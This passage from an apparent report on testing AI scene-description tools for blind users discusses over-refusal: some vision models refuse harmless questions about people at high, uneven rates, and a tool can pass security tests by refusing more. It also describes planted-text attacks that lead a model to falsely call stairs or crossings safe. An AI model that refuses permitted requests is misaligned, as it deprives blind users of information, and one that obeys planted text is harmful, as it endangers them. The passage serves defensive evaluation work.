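Researchers shouldn't send anyone towards a real staircase with a false description. Participants can stand on level ground, listen to the description and say what they would do next. If a trial has to include walking, Chang and colleagues' study is a good model. Two researchers accompanied each participant and stepped in when necessary, and participants could ask for help at any time or give up a task. A clip-on guide helped them find the mute button, so they could talk to the researchers without the AI listening.

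Participants have to agree in advance to hear some false answers, and the researchers should explain every one afterwards. Knowing this will make participants more alert than they are at home, so the trial will probably underestimate how many errors go unnoticed there. An ethics board might allow a general warning that doesn't mention planted text, which would reduce this effect but not remove it.

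### Release, retesting and error reports

A developer should write down its release conditions before seeing any results, because it is tempting to call a 5% failure rate acceptable after measuring it. The conditions in this table, including the numbers, are proposals for discussion.

| Measure | Proposed condition for release | Basis of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | No lower than the previous version on any safety-critical task | Published studies of assistive use |
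| False assurance at stairs and crossings | No failures in 300 independent scenes with planted text | Published attack tests, with a larger sample |
| Other attack success rates and omissions | Below a limit set and published for each task | Published attack tests |
| Delay | At least 95% of warnings in time for the user to stop | Published timing methods, with a new threshold |
| Undetected error | Measured for ordinary and planted errors | Published for ordinary errors, new for planted ones |
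| Loss of usefulness | No more than a small, stated rise in refusals of harmless questions | Published counts of refusals, new as a condition |
| Supplier and data checks | Complete, with any gaps recorded | Proposal |

Current models might well fail the condition on false assurance. A tool with GPT-4o's 12% failure rate behind the filter would have almost no chance of passing 300 scenes. The developer could stop the tool from saying that a path is safe, while still letting it describe what is visible, including any notice or steps. The tool could still leave out the steps, so the developer would have to measure omissions separately.

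One failure in 300 independent trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. The developer can fix the cause and test on a new set of scenes, but repeating the old set until the system passes would not show that it is secure.

Every change of model requires a new security test, even if the new model scores better on ordinary questions. Two models can differ greatly in how well they resist the same attack, as they did in Paredes La Torre's mock shop. New instructions, a different frame rate, stronger compression or an updated filter can also change the test results.

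A full participant trial for every update would be impractical, so the developer could test each update with a fixed set of planted texts and altered pictures. Adding some new ones each time would keep anyone from tuning the product to the old set. The developer could repeat the participant trial when the results or the interface change noticeably. If a supplier might replace a model without notice, the developer could send it the same few dozen pictures every day, which could reveal the change. Answers vary from run to run, so the developer would have to look for a lasting shift in them.

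Even a good test will miss some attacks, so users need an easy way to report a suspicious answer. A spoken command or a labelled button should be enough, and users shouldn't have to work out whether the cause was an attack, a bad photograph or the model. Someone at the company then has to look at the picture, and about 16.5% of VisionPal entries contained sensitive material, such as medical or financial details or people's faces. The app should therefore ask before sending a picture and accept a report without one. Security researchers also need a contact for reporting weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues, for example, reported the one they found in Zhipu to its provider.

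### What testing costs a small developer

A large company can afford a test laboratory, but a two-person team that makes a free app may not. If testing becomes a condition of release, small developers may give up, leaving blind users with fewer tools and more dependent on a handful of firms. That would be a serious loss, because small developers may serve languages and needs that large firms neglect.

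Some of the most important tests, however, need little time or money. Testing with planted notices requires paper, a printer and the product. At two minutes per photograph, 300 photographs would take 10 hours, plus travel between staircases. Chang and colleagues paid participants $50 plus transport for a two-hour session, so 40 participants would cost $2,000 before transport and staff time.

Automatic scoring can be slow as well as unreliable. Zhao and colleagues improved their scorers by adding tools that detect objects and estimate distance, but scoring each answer then took 64–124 seconds instead of about 13.5. Scoring 1,000 answers one at a time would take 18–34 hours instead of about four.

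The expensive parts of an evaluation are computing image attacks, running participant trials in several languages and repeating tests after each update. Model suppliers could compute image attacks once and share the results with every app maker that uses the model. Blind people's organisations could run joint trials for several small apps, with paid participants and a private set of test scenes. Nobody seems to have published the cost of a complete evaluation, so it is hard to say how many small developers could afford one, even with this help.

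Developers could also match the testing effort to the product. An app that reads only typed documents from a flatbed scanner doesn't need a staircase test. But even a small developer needs to test a product that describes stairs, because a false answer from a free app can cause just as serious a fall.

### When caution takes information away

The objection that security measures could reduce blind people's access to information is harder to answer, because a tool can easily score well on a security test by refusing more questions. A tool that never describes stairs, faces or medicine can't describe them falsely, but blind people would lose information that sighted people still have.

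Some existing models refuse so often that blind users would lose many answers. *VISTA* (2026) tested six general models on questions about people in photographs. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 49–65% of the time and Qwen2-VL 35–51%, depending on the ethnic group of the person shown. Both refused most often when the person was Asian, so a blind user would hear less about some people than others. The other four models refused at most 2.2% of the time, which suggests that so many refusals aren't technically necessary.

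The form of a refusal also matters. *VISTA* distinguishes an empty reply, a general disclaimer and an explicit refusal to describe the person. An empty reply is probably the worst for a blind user, who can't tell whether the model refused, the connection failed or the app crashed. A tool that never refuses is still less useful if people have to ask repeatedly for information. One VisionPal participant didn't complain about accuracy in one exchange, but wrote that it felt "like pulling teeth to get all of the information".

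Developers should therefore measure how often the model refuses a question that the picture can answer, and how often it answers one that the picture can't. Tests already exist for how well models abstain when photographs taken by blind people are unclear. Comparing these rates with and without each defence would show whether the defence has made the tool safer or only less informative.

Suppose the filter from the staircase example blurs 1% of harmless notices, one notice in 1,000 is planted, and users miss 40% of false answers. In a million cases, the filter would prevent about 200 undetected errors and blur about 10,000 harmless notices, or 50 for every undetected error prevented. That may be worthwhile at the top of a staircase, but it would not be for restaurant menus. If the system offered to read the blurred text aloud, a false alarm would delay the user by only a few seconds.

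Blind users should help decide how much inconvenience a defence is worth. In the participant trial, they could use versions with weaker and stronger protection, hear the measured error and refusal rates for each, and say which they would choose for reading a medicine packet, reading a menu or walking down an unfamiliar corridor. They may well want different settings for different tasks.
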